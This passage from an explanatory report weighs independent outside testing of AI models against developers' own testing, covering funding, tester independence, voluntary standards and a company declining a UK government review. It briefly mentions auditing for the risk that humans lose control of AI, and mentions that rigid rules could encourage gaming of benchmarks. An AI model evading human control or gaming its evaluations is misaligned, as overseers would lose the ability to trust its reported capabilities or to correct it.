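None of these rules gives the public the item-level results needed to recalculate a score. They also concern severe risks, so their disclosure duties don't cover most claims about coding, mathematics or office work. A company that published a false score could still face action under ordinary consumer protection law, but a regulator would first have to find the error.

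### Who should run the tests

Some critics want outsiders, rather than developers, to measure models' capabilities. In the most ambitious proposal, a company would give an independent organisation access to a model at least a week before release, and the organisation would publish the model's scores on launch day. The organisation would test every company's model under the same conditions, and could add a second score using the company's preferred scaffold. It could also run one company's private benchmark on competitors' models without revealing the questions.

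Supporters of outside testing compare it to Euro NCAP, which has published crash test ratings for cars since 1997. Carmakers objected at first that the tests were too severe, but came to value good ratings because they helped sell cars. AI companies have less reason to volunteer for outside tests while they can choose which of their own results to publish. Governments and large businesses could change that by requiring outside test results before they sign a contract.

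The practical objections are serious, because outside organisations would need money, security and staff who understand the newest models. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million over six months. That would pay for only about 200 sets of tests as expensive as ARC Prize's work on GPT-6 Astra, with nothing left for salaries. A tester also needs independence from the companies that fund it. It could protect that independence by drawing on several funders, so that none could threaten its survival, and by keeping companies off its board.

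Others would rather let developers run their own tests under flexible standards. ISED acknowledges that common reporting makes scores easier to compare but warns that rigid rules could encourage gaming or limit innovation. The best tests change quickly, so a law that named today's benchmarks might soon require companies to report scores that no longer distinguish between models. STREAM and NIST's draft guidance are voluntary for now, so developers can adopt them in part or not at all.

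Voluntary testing also lets a company refuse. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to AISI, a British government institute. In December, the government said in an answer published as *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026) that AISI has a strong relationship with Anthropic and still tests the world's most capable models before release. Both statements can be true, but a customer can't assume that AISI tested any particular model.

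Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about auditing for the risk that humans lose control of AI, because companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the investigators too. She does not expect perfect openness, and METR left the prompts and code out of its report on a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

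Her objection applies less to benchmark scores, since "80% on 500 items" is precise enough to check, but her case for publishing evidence still applies fully. If an independent organisation ran every test and published only the averages, readers would have better reason to trust the numbers but still couldn't recalculate them.
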